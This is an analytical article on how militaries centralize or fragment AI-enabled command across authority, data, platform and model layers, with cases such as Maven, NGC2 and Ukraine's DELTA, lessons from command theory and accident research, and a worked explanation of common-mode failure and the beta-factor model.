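# Centralized and fragmented AI command in militaries, and the risk of common-mode failure

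## Military command, AI, and the four things that can be centralized

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, recommend targets, draft plans and, in a few cases, steer weapons. A military that adopts AI widely has to decide how much its forces will rely on shared AI systems. A centralized architecture runs many of those forces through one integrated system, while a fragmented architecture equips them with systems that different teams developed independently.

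Whether a military centralizes its AI command matters most when something goes wrong. If a hundred units depend on the same software, one flaw can mislead all of them at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. If the hundred units use ten unrelated systems, a flaw in one should not affect the other nine, but the systems may misinterpret each other, and nobody may be able to stop them all. Arguments about centralization are often confused because "centralized" can mean one commander, one pool of data, one program or one AI model. A force can have any one of these without the others.

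### What command and control is

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and equipment a commander uses to direct forces. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (Shanahan, 2024) starts from the official 2017 US definition, which covers both the authority a designated commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission and the arrangement of staff, communications, facilities and procedures that makes that authority effective. In *Army leaders*, the U.S. Army's account of a 2026 field test, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said C2 is about "a commander understanding the fight and acting on it".

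Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary whose account Shanahan retells, described Britain's air defence in 1940 as three connected grids. Sensors found the German bombers, a command network combined their reports and carried orders, and fighters massed on those orders at the right place and time. AI can be used in any of the three, to label objects in a video feed, to merge reports and propose orders, or to guide the weapon.

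### Software that recommends and weapons that choose

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets, plans or assessments to a person who decides. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, analysts ask the system for targets in an area. It combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts by civilians nearby, and returns a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks again, allowing only weapons already in position. The system offers one with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. The officers and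 a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes, and the commander decides.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets itself once someone has launched it, while a decision-support system leaves the decision to a human. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider that a serious gap, because the software has already narrowed the options before the human looks at them.

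Others are less worried. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the main US system speeds up targeting without loss of rigor or judgment, since analysts still review what the AI has labeled. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the US 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had the support of more than 2,000 staff. This doesn't settle the dispute, because each person in the smaller cell presumably had far more machine output to check.

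*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) distinguishes software that describes a situation from software that proposes what to do about it. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check. If it predicts what an enemy general intends, or ranks three plans, there may be no right answer to check against, even afterwards, because a failed plan can still have been the best one available.

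Most military AI in use today supports decisions. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, defines an autonomous drone as one that navigates, decides on board and carries out complex operations without human control, and finds that the vast majority of drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine fall far short of this definition. Most depend on the skill of their pilots. Militaries have a strong incentive to change this, because jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, and an autonomous drone doesn't need the link. But small drones can carry only limited weight and computing power, and the best object-detection models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

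### How a model reaches a commander

A model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an image or a question into an answer. Many military models are narrow. A computer-vision model for drone footage, for example, learns from labeled military images and does one job. A foundation model is large and general-purpose, and developers build many applications on top of it. The best-known kind are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the most advanced are called frontier models (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

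Commanders seldom deal with a foundation model directly. They work through a platform, the software through which users and AI models reach data and issue tasks. The Pentagon's main platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, and the CSIS explainer describes how a model is brought into it. An AI company first trains the model on web text, books, code and other material. Engineers then install it on a classified network, a slow process that has kept the list of available models short. Another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, connects the model to Maven's data and tools. One of these tools answers questions about documents that users upload, another gives assistants access to an organization's own information, and a third lets staff build new functions around the model without writing code.

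The user sees all of this on a map. Vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live video. The user selects the target, compares nearby weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. A language model can look for patterns over time in thousands of those boxes, or propose courses of action in reply to a typed question.

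The quality of an answer depends on the platform and the data as well as the model. The platform determines which records reach the model, what form they take and which actions the user can take afterwards. Two headquarters with the same model may get different advice because their platforms supply it with different data. Headquarters with different models may also get the same bad advice, if the models draw on the same false report.

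### The four layers

That chain from commander to model contains four things that forces can share or keep apart. They are the layers of an architecture.

Authority is the right to decide what forces do, including whether to approve a strike. Units share an authority when one commander can give orders to all of them. Administrative control over the software, such as the power to hire the vendor or schedule an update, is separate from this authority. For example, the office that manages Maven doesn't command the troops who use it.

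Data means the sensor feeds, reports, maps and records that decisions are based on. Units share data when they draw on the same stock of it, even if they view it in different programs.

The platform layer is the software just described. Units that share a platform may all connect to one running service, in which case an outage stops all of them, or each may run its own copy. Separate copies can survive an outage elsewhere, but they still contain the same programming errors.

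Units share a model when the same trained model produces their answers, again either as one service or as many identical copies.

Centralizing one of the four does not necessarily centralize the others. Authority can stay where it was when the platform changes. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from Georgetown University, describes an army version of Maven that helped soldiers choose targets and then passed a request up the chain of command for approval. Two divisions can use that software and answer to different generals. Data can stay separate on a shared platform, as in an agreement between Ukraine and Germany described below. A single platform can also run several models or only one.

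### Three cases

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI, began with Google's Gemini, and the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok in August 2026. Its users belong to many commands and mostly bring their own questions and files, but they share the platform. If the portal goes down, they lose access to all three models at once, whereas a defect in Gemini does not affect the other two.

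A choice of three models provides less variety than it seems to, though, if nearly everyone keeps the default. The organization then runs on one model in practice, with two spares. The actual variety depends on how use divides among the three, which a list of vendors doesn't show.

The opposite case is a force of autonomous drones. Suppose a hundred small units each operate their own drones, and each drone finds and chooses targets on board because jamming has cut its radio. No headquarters directs the attack as it happens, each drone has only the pictures from its own camera, and no common platform connects the drones, so authority, data and platform are all decentralized. But if one manufacturer loaded the same vision model onto every drone, the force is completely centralized at the model layer. A paint pattern that makes one drone mistake a bus for a tank will do the same to the others,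 even though no signal passes between them.

If Steckler's account of current drones is right, no military fields such a force at scale. The case still matters because small drones can't carry or power the larger models, so rival manufacturers may end up using the same few compact ones.

In the last case, one headquarters directs incompatible systems, so authority is fully centralized but the other layers are fragmented. The US military has worked this way for decades. In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that analysts used to sit before "eight disconnected screens" and carry information between them. According to CSIS, some of the material arrived as printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, which produced the platform, estimated that staff spent 97 percent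 of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

That arrangement was slow and exhausting, but an error in one system had to pass through a person before it entered the next, and that person might notice it. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and tired people copying coordinates add errors of their own.

| Case | Authority | Data | Platform | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portal with several vendors' models | Separate | Mostly separate | Shared | Separate, if users really choose differently |
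| Autonomous drones with identical software | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| One headquarters, incompatible systems | Shared | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Although the layers are independent in principle, sharing one makes it easier to share the next. Maven is an example at the model layer. Palantir says its software can work with any vendor's language model, but Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on classified networks, so for a long time Maven's language functions ran on Anthropic's Claude alone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". This dependence became painful when the department ordered Claude's removal.

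### What militaries have now

Maven is the clearest case of centralization under way. It began in 2017 as a project to spot objects in drone video. In September 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reported Cameron Stanley's remark that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data. According to a fuller account of the same talk, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), he also said that Maven was spreading from intelligence into logistics, supply, readiness and budgeting, which he called a "horizontal integration" of data across the department. At US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, Maven already drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

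A senior Pentagon official put the number of Maven Smart System users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the US air campaign against Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). All US combatant commands, the top-level headquarters responsible for a region or function, now use it. Stanley told Congress that it gave everyone from the deployed operator to the president a "single-pane-of-glass", meaning one shared interface. The Pentagon's budget request asks for more than $2 billion and aims to move "software-centric C2" (command and control) onto that interface within a year (DefenseScoop, 2026).

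These claims come from people who want the program to grow, and some need discounting. The "six, eight, ten" systems are the tools that analysts juggled for a task, and the US military owns many more than ten programs. A hundred thousand users is about one in thirty of the department's three million people. In August, anonymous sources in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) cautioned that the Pentagon had disclosed little to show Maven moving beyond fragmented deployments. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November, after the responsible office had become the Super Intelligence Office, its spokespersons would not confirm who directed the program. Still, the direction is clear. Maven's users share a platform and much of their data, and they have also shared vision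 and language models. Authority remains with each commander, under a chain that ends with the president.

GenAI.mil reaches far more people, 1.2 million by May 2026 according to Stanley's testimony, but they mostly use it for writing, planning and administration. The department has cleared its models for sensitive unclassified material. By May 2026, staff had also used it to deploy more than 60,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A fault in GenAI.mil would cause widespread inconvenience before it created danger on the battlefield.

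The US Army is building a more mixed system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), in response to the complaint that each function had its own equipment and data. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*, Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the first division to use it, contrasted a unified data layer with "separate individual hardware boxes." According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the defense company Anduril leads the common data layer, together with Palantir and the software firm Raft. Above that layer, Anduril leads the full set of hardware and software for one division and Lockheed Martin leads it for another, and each tailors applications and algorithms to its division's commander. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the Army hired nine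 more companies in October to write applications for the same base, at a cost of $93.6 million.

*Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes Anduril as saying that "no single company should control every element," though Anduril had just won the element on which the rest depend. The Army calls this element a data layer, but it is also partly a platform, because the data travel through Anduril's Lattice software, and DefenseScoop (2026) notes that AI models and applications run through Lattice too. NGC2 users therefore share data and the lower part of the platform, while applications and some models vary from division to division. Sharing is also incomplete in the field. Lawrence reports that soldiers at a large desert test in July had new drones that were not connected to NGC2.

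NATO has its own version of Maven, which became fully operational on the alliance's classified network in June 2026. The platform supports any AI model, including those of the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). Its users can therefore run different models on the same platform. They exchange data under common standards, but each nation controls its own data.

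Ukrainian units share a software platform and its data but fly many different drones. The platform, DELTA, shows commanders and soldiers the state of the battlefield and helps them manage the fight. A module called Mission Control handles drone operations and feeds a scheme that rewards units with points for verified kills, as Livingstone (2026) describes in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war*. By October 2026 the module had logged more than three million strike missions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026). Mukhina's *Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (2026) reports on another app in use, which lets one operator assign targets to many drone crews from a tablet. The drones come from many manufacturers, who together build millions a year. Different drones do not necessarily carry different AI, however, because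 two manufacturers can put the same model inside different airframes.

In November 2026 Germany agreed to adopt and help develop DELTA, after the German Army tried it in drone exercises. The letter of intent does not give Germany access to Ukraine's combat or other operational data (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Germany will become the first country to receive access to Ukraine’s DELTA*, 2026). The two armies will therefore share a platform but keep separate commanders and data. A programming error in DELTA could affect both armies, but a false report in Ukraine's records should not reach Germany.

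China is harder to classify. Steckler writes that it is marshalling its technology and industry in an attempt to become a world-class military power, but this does not establish whether Chinese units share data, a platform or a model. The table below therefore omits China.

| Arrangement | Authority | Data | Platform | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven (US) | Each commander, under one national chain | Largely shared | Shared | Shared vision models; for a long time one vendor's language models |
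| GenAI.mil | Separate commands | Mostly users' own files | Shared | Several vendors |
| NGC2 | Each division's commander, under the Army's chain | Shared | Shared base, different applications | Partly different by division |
| NATO's Maven | Alliance command, with national limits | Shared under common standards | Shared | Several vendors possible |
| DELTA within Ukraine | National chain | Shared | Largely shared | Unclear for the drones |
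| DELTA in Ukraine and Germany | Separate | Separate | Shared | Unclear |

Every arrangement in the table has a shared platform, at least in part, and no two have quite the same combination of layers. A general verdict for or against centralization would therefore miss most of them. The comparison has to go layer by layer, and it turns on four questions:

- Do failures strike everywhere at once, or do they stay where they began?
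- What does an enemy gain from discovering one weakness?
- How fast can a crisis escalate when machines supply the advice or take the action?
- Who can direct the machines, stop them and correct them?

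## Central direction and delegated decision in human commands

Long before computers, commanders had to decide how much authority to keep and how much to delegate. Their experience concerns only the authority layer, so a military can't use it to decide whether two divisions should run the same vision model. But it includes many cases in which headquarters lost contact with their troops, believed false reports or decided too late, and an AI command system would have to work under the same conditions.

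### Where to bear the uncertainty

The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld studied commanders from antiquity to the Vietnam War in *Command in War* (1985) and concluded that they had always searched for certainty and never found it. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, opens with his account of what an organization can do when it has less information than its task requires. It can process more information or redesign itself and the task so that it needs less. If it does neither, it will perform worse.

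Van Creveld didn't think more processing could ever remove the uncertainty. The enemy hides and lies, and the situation changes while staff are still collecting reports. But a commander can choose which part of the organization bears the uncertainty. If a general demands a report before every move and sends back detailed orders, headquarters knows fairly well what its battalions are doing, but the battalions have to wait, and they're stuck when they meet something the orders don't cover. If the general sets a purpose and leaves the rest to the battalions, each can act on what it sees, but headquarters has to accept not knowing exactly what they are all doing.

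AI is a very large investment in processing more information. The Marine Corps chapter explains why reports get worse as they move up the chain of command. Everyone who passes a report along interprets and delays it, and the commander who finally receives it lacks the eyewitness's sense of how reliable it is. The chapter adds that impressively displayed information looks especially trustworthy. Software such as Maven removes much of the delay. It is less clear whether it restores the sense of reliability, because a confidence score beside a target helps only if it accurately predicts how likely the model is to be wrong.

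More processing doesn't always bring faster decisions, either. *The Myth of Mission Command*, a commentary in The Strategy Bridge, reports that staffs in the Vietnam War needed 24 hours to complete an air tasking order, the plan that assigns missions to aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War and the 1999 war over Kosovo, they needed 72 to 96 hours, despite much better computers. According to the commentary, the highest headquarters could do little to speed up their own decisions, so they slowed the units below them to a common pace. The comparison is rough because the US services ran largely separate air campaigns over Vietnam, and a single plan for all of them is harder to write.

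### Mission command

Armies that choose to reduce their need for information usually do so through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates the purpose of an operation and let them decide how to achieve it. A commander might order a captain to hold a bridge until the brigade has crossed, but leave the captain to decide where to put the machine guns.

The idea, known as *Auftragstaktik*, is German. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* (Simonetti and Tripodi, 2020) traces it to the officers who reformed the Prussian army in the Napoleonic period, among them Gerhard von Scharnhorst and Carl von Clausewitz. Later in the nineteenth century, battlefields were too large to control in detail, so Helmuth von Moltke gave his commanders general directives and encouraged them to think for themselves. Between the world wars, the German field manual *Truppenführung* pushed decisions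 further down, to junior leaders, because radios and motor vehicles had made fighting faster and more spread out. Most Western armies, including the US Army, have since adopted some version of it.

The Marine Corps chapter contrasts this with detailed command, in which information flows up, orders flow down and subordinates obey. Detailed command is slow and works badly when the enemy interrupts the flow. The chapter still recommends it for procedural and technical tasks, and treats the two styles as ends of a spectrum along which every commander moves.

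Organization theorists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. *How Organization Theorists Help Explain Military Power* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2017) explains that when a subordinate makes a decision, the superior doesn't have to make it or collect information for it. So as armed forces grow larger and more complex, they should delegate more and give each officer fewer subordinates to supervise. This contradicts the common intuition that a larger, more complex force needs tighter central control.

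But delegation requires competent subordinates, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the purpose, and armies spend years training for these. The captain at the bridge knows without being told that the job is pointless if the brigade has already crossed somewhere else. A military that wants to give mission-type orders to an AI agent can't assume the agent has this understanding, and would have to test for it.

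### Perrow's dilemma

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and tight coupling. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* defines interactive complexity as the potential for unfamiliar, unplanned or unexpected interactions between a system's parts. In a tightly coupled system, one part affects another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to intervene. The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* explains that when a system has both properties, two or more failures can interact in a way that nobody expected, and tight coupling can turn them into a cascade, even when everyone tries hard to be safe.

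Perrow's argument about authority runs as follows:

1. In a complex system, nobody can write instructions for every combination of failures. The people closest to the trouble have the best chance of understanding it, so they need the discretion to act.
2. In a tightly coupled system, there is no time to work out a response, and an improvised fix in one place can cause damage in another. Planners at the center have to settle the responses in advance, and everyone has to follow them.
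3. Some systems are both complex and tightly coupled.
4. An organization can't give its operators discretion and also require strict obedience to a central plan. However it organizes such a system, it will be unprepared for some of the failures.

The chart in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* groups military early warning with nuclear plants as complex, tightly coupled systems, and "military adventures" with universities as complex but loosely coupled ones. If a company takes the wrong hill, its neighbors usually have time to notice and adjust. That helps explain how armies could delegate so much in land campaigns while keeping missile warning under tight central control.

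AI could move land campaigns toward the dangerous combination of complexity and tight coupling. If software passes one unit's report straight to another unit's weapons, the time to notice a mistake shrinks from hours to seconds, even without fast systems on the enemy's side. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) recommends splitting such a system into units joined by monitored links and accepting the inefficiency. The American analysts at their eight disconnected screens were links of this kind.

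### The reply from the flight deck

The fourth step is the weakest. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), researchers at Berkeley, challenged it with evidence from aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Carriers launch and land jets at short intervals on a crowded deck, which the researchers judged the most extreme and least stable activity their group had studied. On paper a carrier has a steep hierarchy, and they expected a constant series of formal orders and salutes. They were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first.

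Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini later described how authority on a carrier changes with the situation. In routine periods, decisions follow rank. When the pace rises, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, and senior officers may defer to people far below them. In an emergency, everyone switches to a rehearsed drill with assigned roles. If this is right, an organization can have both discretion and central direction, as long as its members know which applies when.

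The reply is good, but carriers are a favorable case. The crew trains together constantly, works on one deck, and in the period of the study had no enemy jamming its radios. A pilot who misses the landing can usually go around and try again, so the coupling is looser than it looks. Designers of an AI command system could copy the rules for when authority shifts more easily than the practice that lets thousands of people recognize the same moment to shift. The sailor's right to halt operations may be easier to transfer, because a force can keep the decision to strike with a few commanders and still let many people call a halt.

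### Attacks on headquarters

In war, an enemy tries to destroy the command center, a danger that nuclear plants and peacetime carriers do not face. The classic case is Iraq's French-built air-defense network, KARI, in 1991. A national operations center in Baghdad supervised regional centers, which supervised smaller posts that directed the fighters and missile batteries.

In the first hours of the Gulf War, coalition aircraft and cruise missiles hit the centers, their communications and the power supply. The coalition also flew drones to get Iraqi crews to switch on their radars, and its aircraft then fired missiles that home in on radar signals. Within days the network had stopped working as a single system. Many batteries survived, but without direction from above they had to use their own radars, which gave them away, or fire without guidance. Guns and small heat-seeking missiles needed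 neither the network nor radar and remained dangerous to low-flying aircraft throughout the war.

KARI, which people often cite as a warning against centralization, is weaker evidence than it seems. Its designers planned for much smaller raids, from Iran or Israel, and a decentralized defense might well have lost to the coalition it faced too. The survival of the simple weapons is stronger evidence, because they faced the same attackers and kept working without central direction.

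Command posts have been targets in Ukraine. Breaking Defense's *Empowered edge versus the centralization trap* quotes a US Army general who called the country "the graveyard of command posts", and notes that Russia has repeatedly lost generals to precision strikes. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, told the outlet that a typical American post, with its cluster of vehicles, antennas and tents, would survive only minutes at the front there. Burying the headquarters doesn't solve the problem, because it must still exchange data with ships, aircraft and troops over links that an enemy can jam or hack, and that Chinese doctrine targets.

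Russia kept fighting after it lost the generals, so such strikes don't decide a war by themselves. They are also directly relevant to where a commander's staff should be located, but only indirectly to who should have authority. A general can spread the staff across ten small sites and still make every decision. Military Strategy Magazine therefore treats dispersing command posts and reorganizing staffs as separate needs. Dispersal makes the central command harder to destroy, but units that depend on its orders will still be left waiting if communications fail.

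### Experiments with command structures

Researchers can't rerun a battle with a different chain of command, so they have tried games and simulations. ELICIT is an online game from a US Defense Department research program. Seventeen players try to work out the who, what, where and when of a fictional terrorist attack from 68 short clues. Each player gets four clues, too few to solve the problem alone. In the hierarchical version, four teams each have a leader, and a coordinator supervises the leaders. In the networked version, any player can share information with any other. In early trials at the Naval Postgraduate School, the networked groups tended to be faster and more accurate.

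This result is only limited evidence for delegation. The hierarchical version limits both who is in charge and who can see which clues, so the difference may come from access to data rather than from the command structure. A commander with all 68 clues on one screen might do as well as the network, and a platform like Maven is meant to provide that screen. The game also has one right answer and no opponent.

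Boss and Gralla (2022), in *Robustness of decentralized decision-making architectures in command and control systems*, tested the distribution of authority more directly by simulating a hierarchy loosely based on the US Air Force's system for controlling aircraft in a theater of war. They ran versions from fully centralized to fully decentralized, and varied the speed of communication, the capability of the aircraft and other assets, and the number of tasks. They defined robustness as the share of these conditions in which a system performs well enough for the mission.

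An invented example shows why that definition matters. Across 100 sets of conditions, a centralized system completes 95 percent of its tasks in the best 20 and 40 percent in the rest, while a decentralized one completes 70 percent in all of them. If the mission requires 90 percent, the centralized system is good enough in 20 sets and the decentralized one in none. If the mission requires only 60 percent, the decentralized system is good enough in all 100, while the centralized one is still good enough in only 20.

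In the simulation, only the centralized system reached the highest performance, but it got worse quickly as conditions deteriorated. The decentralized system had a lower peak but was steadier, so it was more robust when the requirements were modest. Hybrids generally beat both. Boss and Gralla report that the successful hybrids centralized decisions that affected the whole system, such as who gets which resources, and let local units make the decisions that required only local information.

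For AI, this suggests that "centralize or delegate?" is too coarse a question even within the authority layer. One headquarters could decide which sector gets the scarce interceptors while each sector decides what to shoot at. The simulation can't show how AI advice would change either decision, and the slow communication it models is less disruptive than an enemy hunting for the headquarters would be.

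The one study of the three that deals with AI directly has the weakest method. In July 2025, Jensen and Strohmeyer, in *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS report, proposed replacing today's large staffs, whose structure goes back to Napoleon, with small ones built around AI agents. They compared three designs:

- In the Networked Staff, each traditional section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a few officers and gets its own AI agent. The agents pass their work to one another.
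- In the Relational Staff, several teams of agents each produce a complete plan, and a human, probably the commander, chooses among them.
- In the Adaptive Staff, a small human staff works with planning agents, and other agents keep revising the plans as the situation changes.

Jensen and Strohmeyer developed the designs with the help of language models and three workshops of experienced officers. They then had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rate each one against three Chinese campaigns, and collected 90 ratings per design. The average scores were:

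| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| All three, as reported | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The report declares the Adaptive Staff the winner across all scenarios, although the Relational Staff won the landing. It also gives the Adaptive Staff too high an overall score. The design's three averages imply about 4.23, which would still put it first, but by a smaller margin. The other two designs' overall scores match their averages.

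More importantly, the language models rated written descriptions of staffs, and no actual staff fought a campaign. The statistically significant differences mean that the models fairly consistently rated one description above another. The favorable ratings also depended on the assumption of a dispersed, resilient network with plenty of computing power, which the Chinese campaigns would try to destroy. The Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for the AI company Scale AI. The report calls for years of experiments with real staffs, and Jensen's follow-up in The Conversation, *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025), calls for stress tests under cyber and electronic attack.

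The study is more useful for the weaknesses it identifies. The Relational Staff depends on a few highly trained people, whom an enemy might try to kill, blackmail or deceive. The Networked Staff has no such center, but its sections may unintentionally work against each other. Adding AI agents doesn't remove the choice van Creveld described. However, all three designs are for the staff around a commander, so the scores can't show whether a general should delegate to a captain.

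### Does AI favor the headquarters or the subordinate?

The case for headquarters is partly physical. The most capable models need data centers, and a central site makes better use of scarce experts. Modern weapons can also converge on one target from thousands of miles apart, and Kott argues that someone at a higher level has to coordinate them. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, sees "a perfectly coherent argument" for an all-powerful theater commander, who can be very lethal when everything goes right. But he doubts that everything will go right against a thinking enemy, and expects that initiative will have to pass to lower levels.

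AI can also give a junior commander abilities that used to require a headquarters. Breaking Defense describes a company that has field-tested object recognition on a portable computer that receives images over Starlink. Kaushal suggests that small forward posts could plan complex operations without a large staff. An article from the Hudson Institute argues that mission command will depend on this kind of support, because local commanders can't improvise plans by themselves as forces spread out and use more unmanned systems. It recommends that the military give them planning software before spending more on connecting all its units and systems.

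In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) think headquarters and field units can both gain. Detailed data would flow up from the field, and AI would send back only what each unit needs. In their opening example, a Ukrainian captain sees one suspected armored column on a screen and requests a strike within moments, while analysts at headquarters study the whole front. But somebody has to decide what the captain doesn't see. If headquarters decides, it can steer the captain without giving an order, and the captain may not notice.

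Both camps see a temptation to control tactical decisions from above. Matei and Reed warn that better visibility may lead senior officers to supervise every tactical decision. Simonetti and Tripodi fear that a commander who can reach every unit will turn from a coach into a chess player, and that political leaders may bypass the levels of command in between. The temptation may be strongest in China, where the army belongs to the Communist Party and, in its self-criticism, complains of junior officers who can't cope with uncertainty. Some Chinese military writers nevertheless want AI to empower frontline commanders.

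*Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control* (Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues, 2021) raises a different concern, about giving command functions to AI. A system tuned for speed may fail to recognize an event unlike any it has encountered and keep recommending actions just as quickly. The paper proposes exposing command systems to small, deliberate shocks so that people and software learn from them.

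The dispute depends mostly on whether communications hold up. Boss and Gralla's results favor central control when communications are fast and reliable and the mission demands the highest performance, and delegation when communications are poor and a lower standard is acceptable. Exercises usually have better communications than wars, which biases peacetime judgments toward central control. A centralized system that does brilliantly in exercises may lose the most when jamming starts, so a military that wants to delegate in war has to practice with its communications cut.

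## What common-mode failure is and how to calculate it

Training with its radios off can teach a force to fight without a headquarters, but it doesn't prepare the force for an error in software that all its units use. Identical programs can fail together even when they exchange no messages.

Common-mode failure, also called common-cause failure, is the failure of several units from one shared cause. Engineers still have no generally accepted definition after almost five decades of analysis, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The definitions agree on the shared cause but differ on details, such as how close together in time the failures have to be.

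### Three ways to lose ten batteries

Suppose ten air-defense batteries protect a city, and all ten get their targets from one radar. If a missile destroys the radar, the batteries are undamaged but useless. The radar was a single point of failure, a component whose loss disables everything that depends on it.

In a second case, each battery has its own radar. One battery runs out of missiles, so its neighbors have to cover its sector as well as their own. They run out sooner than planned, and the batteries next to them take on the extra work. This is a cascade, in which one unit's failure causes the next.

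In a common-mode failure, the batteries all fail for the same reason, without affecting one another. Each has its own radar, computer and interceptors, but all ten computers run the same program. That program doesn't recognize a new type of missile, so all ten batteries let it through.

The three problems need different remedies. A spare radar solves the first and spare missiles help with the second, but a spare battery with the same program does not help with the third.

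Rausand's *Common Cause Failures* splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why a unit failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. With the unrecognized missile, the root cause is a gap in the program, and the coupling factor is that ten batteries run it. Coupling factors are similarities between units, and Rausand's list includes shared software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Ten batteries with ten different programs can therefore still fail together if one crew miscalibrates all their radars. The failures don't have to be simultaneous. In Rausand's example, humidity slowly ruins a room full of gas detectors, which may fail over a long period.

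Real accidents can combine all of these, as the account of Three Mile Island in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) shows. The accident began as a cascade when a leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which then shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left valves closed on both emergency lines, so both lines failed from the same cause. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators relied heavily on one indicator light for that valve's position, so the light was close to a single point of failure, and its signal was misleading. They took eight minutes to discover the closed valves and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

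### The average and the worst case

Suppose each of the ten batteries has a 5 percent chance of failing in each raid. On average, 0.5 batteries fail per raid (10 × 0.05), whether or not they share a flaw. A shared flaw changes how the failures are spread across raids.

If the batteries fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If every failure comes from one shared flaw, either all ten work or all ten fail, so the chance of losing them all is 5 percent.

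| Outcome of a raid | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No battery fails | 60% | 95% |
| At least one fails | 40% | 5% |
| Four or more fail | 0.1% | 5% |
| All ten fail | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Which column is better depends on what the batteries are for. If the city needs seven working batteries to survive, it falls when four or more fail, and the shared flaw makes that about 50 times as likely. But if a "failure" means that a battery shoots down an airliner, and one such mistake could start a war, the shared flaw is safer. It causes mistakes in only 5 percent of raids instead of 40 percent, although in those raids all ten batteries may shoot down airliners.

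An engineer can't detect any of this by testing batteries one at a time, because the failure rate will be 5 percent in both cases.

### The beta-factor model

Most real equipment lies somewhere between the two columns, since some failures have a shared cause and others don't. In 1975 the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed a simple way to calculate with such a mixture, and Rausand describes it as the most commonly used model of its kind. It needs two numbers:

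- *p* is the probability that a given unit fails, from any cause.
- *b*, which engineers write as the Greek letter beta, is the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause.

The chance of a shared failure is then *bp*, and the chance that a given unit fails for reasons of its own is (1 − *b*)*p*. Two units both fail if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail separately:

P(both fail) = (1 − *b*)²*p*² + *bp*

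(The sum slightly overcounts, because both things could happen at once, but for small numbers the error is negligible.)

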